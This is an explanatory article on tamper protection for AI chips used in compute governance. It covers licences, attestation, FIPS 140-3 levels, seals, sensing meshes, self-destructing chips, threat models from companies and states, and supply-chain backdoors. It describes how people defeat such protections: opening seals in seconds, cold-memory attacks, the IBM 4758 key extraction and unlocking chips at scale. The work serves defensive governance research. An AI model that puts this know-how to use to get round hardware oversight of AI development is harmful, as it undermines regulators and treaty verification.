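# Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant hardware in AI chip governance

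## What do the four terms mean, and why do AI chips need them?

Tamper protection is the part of hardware security that deals with people who have physical access to a device. Bank cards, SIM cards and cash machines rely on it. Some researchers and policy analysts now want it for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies install by the thousand to train and run large AI models. They propose to govern AI partly through the chips, which might stop working without a current licence or report how much computing they have done. The company or government constrained by these rules would own the chips, so it could open the case and study what is inside for as long as it liked.

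*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a major aim of past work on chip security was to keep users' secrets safe from outsiders, whereas in AI chip governance "the users themselves could be attackers". Early payphone cards had the same problem, as Ross Anderson describes in his textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*. The cards stored prepaid units in a counter, and the licence on an AI chip would also depend on a counter. The card reader supplied the voltage for changing the card's memory through a separate contact. Cardholders covered that contact with sticky tape so that the counter could no longer go down, which gave some cards unlimited calls.

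### Licences and signed reports

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of an AI chip or related hardware that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term "on-chip governance mechanism" for the same thing. Verification shows whether the chip's owner followed the rule, and enforcement prevents the owner from breaking it. Some HEMs would need new silicon, while others might need only new firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) on chips that already have suitable security features.

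An operating licence is a HEM that enforces a limit on how much work a chip can do. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that is a short digital file granting a stated amount of work, counted for example in clock cycles. The issuer, perhaps a regulator, signs the file with a private key, and the chip uses the matching public key, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, to check that the licence is genuine. The file also identifies the one chip it is for, so an owner can't use it on several chips, and carries a number that must be higher than the previous licence's, so it can't be reused. A meter on the chip counts the work, and once the allowance is used up, the chip slows or shuts down until a new licence arrives. Intel already sells something similar commercially through its On Demand scheme, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

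A report of computing use is a HEM that verifies, and it relies on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its own state or the work it has done. The chip generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives out the public one in advance. After a training run, it signs the meter's reading with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (ISO/IEC, 2025), an international standard, defines attestation more narrowly, as a way for an outsider to verify a module's identity and its other physical or logical characteristics. A report of computing use extends the idea to the work the device has done.

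The cryptography in both schemes protects against forged files and copied licences. It doesn't stop an owner from replacing the stored public key with their own and signing their own licences, or from cutting the meter out of the circuit. An owner who can read the private key out of the chip can also use any computer to sign a report with any figure in it, and the report will pass the regulator's check. CNAS wrote in 2024 that makers do not typically design the commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

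### One server, opened four times

A tamper-resistant device makes physical interference slow, expensive or likely to fail, and resistance is always a matter of degree. A tamper-evident device shows lasting traces of interference that an inspector can find, but does not stop it. A tamper-responsive device ("tamper-respondent" in O'Gara and colleagues' wording) detects interference and immediately erases its secrets or disables itself. Tamper-proof literally means impossible to tamper with, but people use it loosely for strong resistance, strong response or both.

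Suppose a company wants to use its chips more than its licences allow. A technician pulls a server out of the rack, opens it and tries to disable the licence check.

If the server is only tamper-resistant, the technician has to get through hard resin or reach a deeply buried circuit, which might take weeks and ruin several chips. A company with enough money and spare chips may still manage to remove the licence check. Nobody outside the building would know, because tamper resistance alone leaves no record that it was defeated.

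If the server is only tamper-evident, the technician may break a seal and get inside within the hour, and the chip runs without a licence the same day. The regulator finds out when an inspector next looks at that server, perhaps months later. If nobody inspects it, the tampering goes undetected. Smith (2010) writes in *Hardware Security Modules* that tamper evidence "does not help if there is no audit mechanism".

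A tamper-responsive server detects when its lid is opened and erases its keys before the technician can reach them. If the chip needs one of those keys to start, the company can no longer use the chip and knows this immediately. The regulator may not know yet, because a chip that has erased its keys stops communicating, much as a broken or unplugged chip would.

If the server were tamper-proof, the technician would fail, the licence check would keep working, and there would be nothing to discover. The term describes this result without specifying how to achieve it, and many specialists doubt that anyone can. Smith writes that marketing people like to brag about tamper-proof modules, while the colleagues who design and break physical protections insist that there is no such thing. ISO's *Secure cryptographic devices (retail)*, a standard for bank equipment, states that absolute security "is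 not achievable in practical terms".

O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" and "tamper-resistant" relative to a list of attackers. Tamper-proof measures put tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker, and tamper-resistant measures put it beyond the budgets of some. These definitions are workable, but they mean that the same enclosure can be tamper-proof when the owner is a start-up and only tamper-resistant when the owner is a government with its own chip laboratories. A claim that hardware is tamper-proof is therefore indefinite unless it names the attacker.

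Of the four terms, only resistance and proof, in O'Gara and colleagues' sense, lie on a common scale, that of the attacker's costs. Evidence is what lets other people learn of an attack later, and response is what the device does when the attack happens. A device can be good at one of these and bad at another. A paper seal, for example, gives evidence but almost no resistance. Early bank security modules responded to an open lid by cutting the power to the memory that held the keys, but an attacker could cut through the casing instead, as Anderson recounts.

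A device can also combine all of these protections, and good ones do. The IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor that banks used in the early 2000s, had a resin-like package so hard that it snapped drill bits. According to Smith, an evaluation laboratory compared its test unit to a porcupine. The package resisted tampering, and the broken bits stuck in it were decent evidence of an attempt. Circuits also monitored the electrical properties of a conductive mesh inside the package for signs of a breach, so that the device could erase its keys. These protections support each other because the device has to erase its keys before the attacker reaches them, and the hard package gives it more time to do so.

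Smith and ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015) both list tamper detection separately. With tamper detection, the device itself senses an attack while it is happening, whereas tamper evidence lets a person see afterwards that one took place. Detection protects a chip only if the device then responds, so "tamper-responsive" covers both the sensing and the response.

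### Worthless keys

The vocabulary comes from the protection of secret keys, first military and then financial. Anderson traces the practice back centuries. Navies weighted their codebooks so that sailors could throw them overboard before capture, and Russian one-time pads (sheets of key material for a single use) were on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. These methods all needed someone to act, and surprise attacks often left no time, so engineers tried to make the destruction automatic. They built some mechanical cipher machines to erase the key settings when the case was opened, a form of tamper response that long predates electronics.

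Tamper resistance and tamper evidence became pressing after a spy case in which members of the Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for more than 20 years. Engineers began to think harder about protecting keys on their way to users. Anderson gives their goal as "to reduce the street value of key material to zero". They could use a tamper-resistant device, from which a thief could not readily extract the key, or a tamper-evident one, which would not stop the theft but would make it obvious. Paper keys, for example, travelled in "tattle-tale containers" that showed whether anyone had opened them.

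The second way works for keys because a navy that knows of a theft can stop using the stolen key and issue another, which makes the stolen one useless. People now use the same word for AI chips, where discovering tampering doesn't guarantee a remedy. By the time an inspector finds a broken seal on a server, the owner may have finished training an unlicensed model, and no one can cancel a model as they would a key. Evidence can still deter an owner who fears discovery.

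In the 1970s, Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a sealed black box to manage bank customers' PINs, partly because of worries about the banks' own staff. These boxes, called hardware security modules, are small computers in strong metal cases. The first ones relied mainly on lid switches that destroyed the keys when a maintenance crew opened the case. The bank's trusted custodians then reloaded the keys. But a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next, so makers separated the parts that needed servicing from a core set in solid epoxy. The bank that owned the module wanted this protection to work, whereas the owner of a licensed AI chip may want it to fail.

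### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

In 1994 the US government issued FIPS 140-1, which gave buyers of such modules a way to compare them. The current version is FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). This short document refers readers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, for the requirements, as NIST's *Transition to FIPS 140-3* explains. ISO/IEC published a revised edition in February 2025, also with four levels, but according to NIST, the US and Canadian validation programme uses the 2012 text.

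The standard covers eleven areas, including software, authentication and physical security, and sets four levels for each. A module can have a different level in each area as well as an overall rating, so anyone who requires "level 4" hardware should specify which rating they mean. The table lists the physical requirements, based on a summary of the rules by the chip maker AMD, *Physical Security* (2024), and the table in *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) by the testing laboratory atsec.

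| Physical level | What it adds | Corresponding term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | None |
| 2 | Tamper-evident technology; an opaque cover that hides the workings | Tamper-evident |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; barriers to probing through openings; sensors on removable covers and doors that trigger immediate erasure of unprotected secrets; individually identifiable seals; protection against abnormal operating conditions, or tests under them | Tamper-resistant, and tamper-responsive at covers and doors |
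| 4 | Detection and response around the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and against deliberately induced faults | Tamper-responsive throughout |

No level corresponds to tamper-proof. The requirement about abnormal conditions guards against an attacker who freezes a module, cuts the power, breaks in and reads the keys before they fade. This attack is possible because some memory chips keep their contents for several seconds after losing power below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

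The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most. At level 3, the required sensors guard the covers and doors, so an attacker who goes through the wall only has to overcome the wall's strength. At level 4, the device must detect a breach anywhere in the enclosure. Anderson, writing about earlier versions of the standard, calls the gap "huge" and reports that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM engineers had originally proposed six levels, and the US standard adopted only the first three and the sixth, which became level 4. For decades, many of the better commercial products aimed for protection between levels 3 and 4, which the trade called "level 3.5" or "3+".

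These levels form a scale, which may be one reason people treat the four terms as one, but the scale measures how well secrets are protected. Levels 3 and 4 require a device to respond to tampering by erasing keys and similar data, which would leave an AI chip's arithmetic circuits intact. Erasure stops the chip only if the designer has made one of the erased keys necessary for starting it, an option that O'Gara and colleagues suggest.

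The ladder also assumes that the attacker is someone other than the operator. NIST gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples, and says the main goal of an effective security system is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. It adds that conformance does not by itself make a module secure, and it makes the operator responsible for ensuring sufficient protection. With a HEM, the operator is the suspected attacker. The original working group had in mind settings that ranged from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. A data centre full of licensed chips fits both descriptions, because its guards work for the party that the licence is meant to restrain.

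## How do the protections work, and how well have they held?

Since a data centre's guards work for its owner, protection for a licensed AI chip has to come from the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways of building it. The paper's proposed system, flexHEG, has two parts. A guarantee processor, a small chip that outsiders can audit, monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both chips keeps the owner from interfering with either. The enclosure could hold one chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack, and it could be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive.

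### Seals and cameras

Inspectors who monitor nuclear materials put seals on containers and leave cameras running around the clock. Petrie and Aarne think both methods would be fairly simple to adapt to AI chips, and data centres typically have cameras already. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it is quicker to build. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and that the result could be in use within one to three years.

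Seals have a poor record, however. Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent 15 years attacking them. They count a seal as "defeated" if they can take it off and put it back, or fit a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported that the team had quickly defeated every seal it tested, using low-tech methods available to almost anyone. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gave results for 244 seals, some of them used in nuclear applications. One practised person working alone needed a median of 43 seconds for the fastest attack on each seal. The tools cost a median of $5, and the team took a median of 12 minutes to devise the attack. Expensive electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones, and each extra dollar in price added an average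 of 0.3 seconds to the time it took to defeat a seal.

These figures may overstate the attackers' success, because the team confirmed only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors, and judged 34% successful based solely on its own experience. Johnston also found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60% of the attacks, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seals. But the 2002 study found that users almost never made such changes.

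Petrie and Aarne know about this record but argue that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's chips would still be hard to hide. The seals add little to that difficulty. At 43 seconds each, one person could open and reseal 10,000 servers in about 120 hours, although altering the chips inside would take much longer. Most of the protection would come from the cameras, which also need protection because they are in the owner's building.

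### Enclosures that generate their own key

Johnston blamed a basic flaw in conventional seals, which have to preserve the signs of tampering until an inspector arrives. In the meantime, an intruder can hide those signs or replace the seal with a counterfeit. He proposed "anti-evidence" seals instead, which store a piece of information when they are installed and erase it as soon as they detect tampering. The inspector checks that the information is still there, and an intruder would have to recreate the erased information to hide the tampering. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes.

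An enclosure can apply the same principle to a cryptographic key. Petrie and Aarne describe one that contains a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that measures a piece of hardware's unique physical characteristics and derives a secret key from them. The circuit might measure the electrical properties of a conductive mesh embedded in the enclosure's wall. If someone drills through the wall, the measurements change and the circuit can no longer produce the right key. Without that key, the chip can't sign reports or decrypt its stored data. Petrie and Aarne call this a mixture of tamper evidence and tamper response, because the chip loses its secrets and outsiders can see from the missing signature that something has happened.

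Such an enclosure needs no battery, because damage destroys the key whether or not the power is on. However, generating a key can take seconds, and a device may have to respond to some attacks within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors to handle these fast attacks. The key also passes through ordinary wiring whenever the chip uses it, and an attacker with laboratory equipment might read it there. Designers could arrange the wiring so that nobody can reach it without first breaking the mesh.

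### Meshes, sensors and batteries

A tamper-responsive enclosure checks its walls continuously. A conductive track winds through them, and a circuit measures the track's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A cut changes the reading and triggers the response. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, University of Cambridge, 2001) describes the mesh that protected the IBM 4758, a processor used by banks. Four overlapping zigzag tracks ran through a sheet of urethane, which IBM set in a chemically similar material. The tracks were hard to find, and an attacker who removed the material around them was very likely to damage them.

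Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. The 4758 erased its keys if it became too cold, and it had a radiation sensor because X-rays, like cold, can make memory chips retain their contents. Petrie and Aarne add sensors for lasers and voltage disturbances. They recommend spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the system at a single point. A battery keeps the system running if external power is cut.

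### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. A bank's security module protects keys, so a thief who makes it erase them gains nothing. AI chips also hold secrets, including the key that signs their reports and the weights of the model they are running (the numbers that training produces). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for chips that protect models even under physical attack. But an owner who wants to escape a licence wants to use the computing circuits, which erasure leaves intact.

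Designers could encrypt a chip's firmware so that the chip won't work once the key is erased, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop sophisticated attackers. Attackers who obtained the firmware just once could unlock all their chips, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

Enforcement therefore needs a response that permanently disables the chip before the attacker can reach the licence check. Petrie and Aarne name three options:

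- **Overvoltage.** Large capacitors charge up during normal operation and, when the sensors detect tampering, discharge into critical parts of the chip and burn them out. This requires no change to the main chip, so it is a good candidate for retrofitting.
- **Antifuses.** These are microscopic switches that start open and close permanently when a high voltage is applied. The designers would scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip and make it work only with a certain pattern of open and closed switches. Tampering would then close them en masse. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but it can't be retrofitted because it has to be part of the chip's design.
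- **Reactive material.** A small electrical pulse ignites nanothermite on the chip's surface, and the intense heat destroys the components beneath it. Petrie and Aarne describe this option as more experimental and leave open whether it would suit existing chips.

A self-destruct mechanism in every AI chip would be an obvious target for saboteurs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the same proposal, proposes making permanent disablement optional. It also proposes keeping the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

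Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially to protect their models' weights. That work may not extend to disabling the chip, because a company guarding its own model wants the secrets erased during an attack but has little reason to pay for a chip that destroys itself.

### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Protection can also go inside the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" among the circuits that do the computing. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does so only while it has a valid licence.

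Each block has its own meter and its own copy of the public key for checking licences, wired into its circuits. The block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it, via the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The licence that comes back is valid only for that number, and each new licence has to match a new number, so old licences can't be reused.

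Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. To remove the restrictions on a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the essential circuits next to them. Defenders in computer security usually have to succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and Petrie argues that his design reverses this. The chip also holds no secret to steal, because nobody can forge a licence with its public key.

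Thousands of identical blocks would all share any design flaw, so Petrie would mix several types, including some that use no cryptography. One such block holds 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. After about 100 licences over five years, someone who had recorded them all would know at most half the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next licence. That takes about 2^25, or 34 million, attempts, which would last about a year if the block imposes a one-second delay on each.

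This design has not been built, and chip designers would have to include it in a new generation of chips. Petrie acknowledges that a faulty block could shut down a legitimate user's chip. A chip has to send out only about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, but even that may worry operators of data centres cut off from outside networks. He also lists secure enclosures among the additional defences, so the blocks may supplement an enclosure rather than replace it.

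### Heat, cables and repairs

Fitting an enclosure around an AI chip is harder than fitting one around a bank's security module. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the barrier surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through it, and each opening is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending the air through a metallised foam that blocks any straight path to the inside, and using radio measurements to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

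Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and any data that leaves the enclosure must be encrypted so that the owner can't read or change it in transit. Petrie and Aarne estimate that on an H100, encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would use about 3% of the computing power. Encrypting all traffic to and from the chip's memory would use about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. For comparison, they guess that developers would typically regard a 1–2% increase in cost as a significant burden, or 5% if regulations required it. Dedicated encryption hardware might reduce the computing power that encryption uses.

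Repairs are a bigger problem for large enclosures. Petrie and Aarne recount that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Only some of these faults need a technician, but for security nobody should open an enclosure once it is closed. The more chips an enclosure contains, the more likely it is that one will fail, and the more chips an attacker gains by breaking in. Makers could include spare chips so the system survives a few failures. This works better in racks where every chip connects to central switches than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

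False alarms have discouraged the use of tamper sensors. In *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996), Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn describe a family of smart-card processors with a circuit for detecting abnormal clock signals. Ordinary fluctuations at power-up set it off so often that the card's operating system stopped using it. A bank can reload keys after a false alarm, but a chip that has destroyed itself can't be restored. Even if each chip averaged only one false alarm every thousand years, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year.

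Building the protection into new chips would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Retrofitting would be faster, but the added parts might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), governance built fully into the chip was still unavailable for most hardware in April 2026.

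### The IBM 4758 and its successors

Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the best current enclosures, but they note that an older IBM processor, the 4758, was broken. Its enclosure survived, but in 2001 Clayton and Bond extracted all the exportable keys of the banking software that came with it. They needed about 20 minutes of access, the permissions of one bank insider, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. University of Cambridge researchers knew of no successful physical attack on the device. They stressed that the US government's top-level validation covered its hardware and basic firmware but had never covered the banking software. IBM released a fix in February 2002, and Todd Arnold of IBM wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that year that there were no reports of anyone using the method against a card in service. A licence on an AI chip could fail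 in the same way, through a mistake in the software inside an intact enclosure.

Few products have reached level 4, the top FIPS level. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines, all rated under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for IBM's 4770 card, had an end date of 21 September 2026, and SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* gives the same date for moving all FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. The move doesn't make the devices weaker, but any current level 4 certificate now has to be under FIPS 140-3. At least two candidates have been waiting for one. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) lists Private Machines' next enclosure as awaiting review in September 2025, and Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes its own module as still in validation.

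The lack of publicly known breaks is only modest evidence that the protections are strong. IBM and Private Machines disclose little about their defences, as is common in hardware security, so outsiders have little to examine. An intelligence agency that had found a way to defeat them would be unlikely to announce it.

AI chips on sale today have much weaker physical protection. Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 level 2 certificate, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Nvidia also offers confidential computing, which runs a customer's work in a protected environment and uses attestation to show what software is loaded there. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim this would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They thought it might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it.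 Even when it works, it can only verify what software is loaded and can't stop the owner from running other software that contains no checks.

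## What does each protection achieve against a state?

A company might struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the protection on its chips, but a state can hide a much larger effort or carry it out openly. CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same scheme. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered.

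Modest tamper resistance may stop attackers who spend little. Attackers who fear discovery want to avoid leaving traces, so CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. If attackers don't fear discovery, the hardware itself has to stop them. Even an attacker with little money, such as a smuggler with a few hundred chips, may not fear discovery, because no inspector knows where the chips are.

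### Covert and overt adversaries

Petrie and Aarne draw a simpler distinction between covert adversaries, who cheat only if they are likely to go unnoticed, and overt adversaries, who are willing to break the rules openly. They consider four uses of their flexHEG system.

| Use | Likely attacker | Chips the attacker must alter | Protection that could suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company, acting covertly | Many, for a large training run | Tamper evidence with random inspections |
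| Treaty verification | A state, acting covertly | Many, for a large training run | Tamper evidence, if inspectors have access and discovery has a price |
| Treaty enforcement | A state, acting covertly or overtly | Thousands or even millions | Tamper response that permanently disables the chip |
| Protecting model weights | Outside thieves or rogue employees | Perhaps one | Tamper response that erases keys and data in time |

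Petrie and Aarne expect a company that tampers with its own chips to involve only a few trusted people, because employees might expose it. It might alter a small number of chips and report them lost, or exploit a firmware flaw and plead ignorance. But companies sometimes manage larger deceptions. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify cars to cheat emissions tests.

A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the same task. Petrie and Aarne still treat a state as a covert adversary when the purpose is verification, because if it openly broke the treaty there would be nothing left to verify. Enforcement needs tamper response because it has to work even after a state has decided to break its commitments.

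When the protection guards model weights, the chips' owner usually wants it to work. A thief who has copied the weights doesn't need to hide a broken seal, so the device has to erase its keys and data before the thief can reach them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any chip that stops sending it and avoid reusing a compromised one. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of the flexHEG reports that the owner is sometimes the one stealing the weights. A state might want to move a powerful model to hardware the treaty doesn't cover, and compromising a single chip may be enough to do so.

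### The odds of discovery

A simple calculation shows why the number of chips matters. Suppose inspectors examine a randomly chosen share *p* of all chips, and each inspection of an altered chip reveals the tampering with probability *d*. The chance that inspectors both choose a particular altered chip and notice the alteration is *pd*. If a state alters *n* chips, and the outcome for each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one discovery is about

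1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

If *p* is 1% and *d* is 50%, for example, the chance of discovery is 0.5% for one altered chip, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000.

Tamper evidence is therefore much better suited to catching large secret training runs than to catching weight theft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, defines large-scale AI computing as using thousands of chips for several months. If a state altered 16,000 chips, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3, inspectors who examined 1% of all chips could miss the tampering on 97% of the altered chips they examined and still have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

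To deter a state, discovery must also lead to a penalty. Suppose tampering is free and the state keeps what it gains even if inspectors catch it. If the state weighs only expected gains and losses, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of discovery. With a 39% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed about two and a half times the gain. With a 0.5% chance, it must exceed 200 times the gain.

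The weak point is the assumption that the outcomes are independent. All the chips may have the same type of seal, and a state that learns to open and close it without leaving a trace lowers *d* for every chip at once. If *d* falls to zero, the state is no more likely to be caught altering a million chips than altering one.

Even the possibility that a state has such a method lowers the chance of detection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state can defeat the seal perfectly, and a 50% chance that it can't and inspectors always notice tampering. The average value of *d* is still 50%, but the chance of discovering 1,000 altered chips falls from 99% to 50%, and inspecting more chips would not raise it. The Los Alamos team's success against every seal it tested suggests that inspectors should take this possibility seriously. Petrie and Aarne recommend layering different kinds of tamper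 evidence and resistance, so that a state would need several methods to defeat them.

### Chips that nobody inspects

Inspectors can choose chips at random only if they know which chips exist and who has them. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose an international registry. On each visit, inspectors would look for signs of tampering and check that the registered owner still had the chip. Owners would send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, so that they couldn't explain a missing chip by saying it had broken. The chips could also log when they were switched off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps.

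A seal makes no difference on a smuggled chip, because *p* is zero when the chip's location is unknown. CNAS wrote in 2024 that smuggling was already happening and could grow significantly. Petrie notes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet, so his security blocks depend on regular new licences. The smuggler then has to defeat the licence check, and tamper resistance or tamper response can make that difficult.

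A state can also reduce *p* to zero by refusing to let inspectors in. Other governments would at least know about the refusal and could treat it as a violation. Aarne and Petrie note that under an agreement that relies only on verification, the chips' users can stop cooperating at any time, so the agreement depends on the threat of retaliation.

If the chips need licences, the issuer can also refuse to renew them. The state can keep using its chips until the current licences run out, which takes up to three months if they are quarterly. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but Petrie suggests making them last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work. If a licence counts clock cycles, the owner can also secretly leave chips idle and save up their allowance to use later.

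### Breaking the rules openly

Once the licences run out, a state that wants to keep using the chips has to remove the licence check. It has already broken the agreement openly, so other governments would learn little from evidence of tampering. Tamper response can still prevent the state from using the chips, provided its engineers can't defeat the response on a large scale.

Petrie and Aarne imagine a state assigning thousands of experts to find a flaw and then systematically disabling the protection on many chips. They believe states can probably break into today's best enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

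Much depends on how long each chip takes to unlock. If each of a state's 100 workstations took a week to unlock one chip, unlocking 100,000 chips would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. If engineers cut the time to an hour per chip, the same workstations could finish in about six weeks by running around the clock. Even if four out of five chips destroyed themselves, the state would have 20,000 left, more than Meta used for Llama 3. Putting 72 chips in each enclosure would make the task easier, because the state would have only about 1,400 enclosures to open.

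Petrie's security blocks are meant to keep an attacker's cost per chip high, and the circuits on advanced chips are too fine for the most common ion-beam editing tools. But he is mainly concerned with a secret non-state project that has perhaps $1 billion to spend, which is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, the smallest number he aims to protect. He calls an overt attack by a state the "ambitious" threat model.

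### The nuclear-safeguards standard

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance hardware should not have to be tamper-proof. The paper proposes a standard of "tamper-evident assurance", modelled on how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA combines records of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

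The argument rests on three tiers of adversary:

- **Commercial actors** mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence checks. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can, in principle, deal with these attacks.
- **Well-resourced non-state actors** can also attack selected chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage while a chip checks its licence.
- **Nation-states** have specialised laboratories where they can edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip.

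Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit thousands of chips one by one. On this view, protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, while against states it only needs to ensure that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later.

Governments may also find seals and inspections easier to accept than remote shutdown. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets another country disable their chips remotely, and notes that the IAEA has no such power over nuclear facilities.

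The claim that physical attacks don't scale is uncertain, however. Ansari gives no estimate of the cost per chip and acknowledges that nobody has yet built flexHEG or Petrie's security blocks, or tested them against physical attacks. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block is enough for defences against voltage attacks and the leakage of secrets through power use.

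Tamper evidence does not directly protect against a state that openly breaches an agreement or refuses to admit inspectors. The IAEA needs the consent of member states and can't enforce its findings alone, and Ansari expects an equivalent body for AI to have the same limits. Diverted chips would also be harder to find than nuclear material, which emits radiation that border detectors can pick up. Ansari includes hardware off-switches among the core mechanisms for a multilateral treaty, which suggests that evidence of tampering would not be enough on its own.

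### Chips compromised in the factory

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through the supply chain. A state could insert a backdoor, a hidden way around the protections, while a chip is being designed, manufactured or packaged. Every chip in the production run might then have it. Their seals would be intact because nobody had opened the chips after delivery, so inspectors who looked only for signs of tampering would miss the backdoor.

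States subject to a treaty may also help design the hardware that enforces it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Such a weakness could defeat both tamper evidence and tamper response.

Aarne and Petrie propose close supervision of production. Factory machines could be locked to the approved design, and a different organisation from the manufacturer would test the chips. Customers would receive chips at random, so that a state couldn't arrange to buy a compromised batch. Inspectors would also extensively test about one in every 1,000 finished devices and examine its circuits in detail. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 devices were compromised, there would be a 63% chance of at least one being in the sample. For 100 compromised devices, the same formula gives only a 10% chance.

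These figures assume that inspectors recognise a backdoor when they see one. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden modifications are becoming harder to find as chips grow more complex. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) evaluates existing countermeasures and concludes that none is sufficient by itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem in using secure areas of chips for such monitoring.

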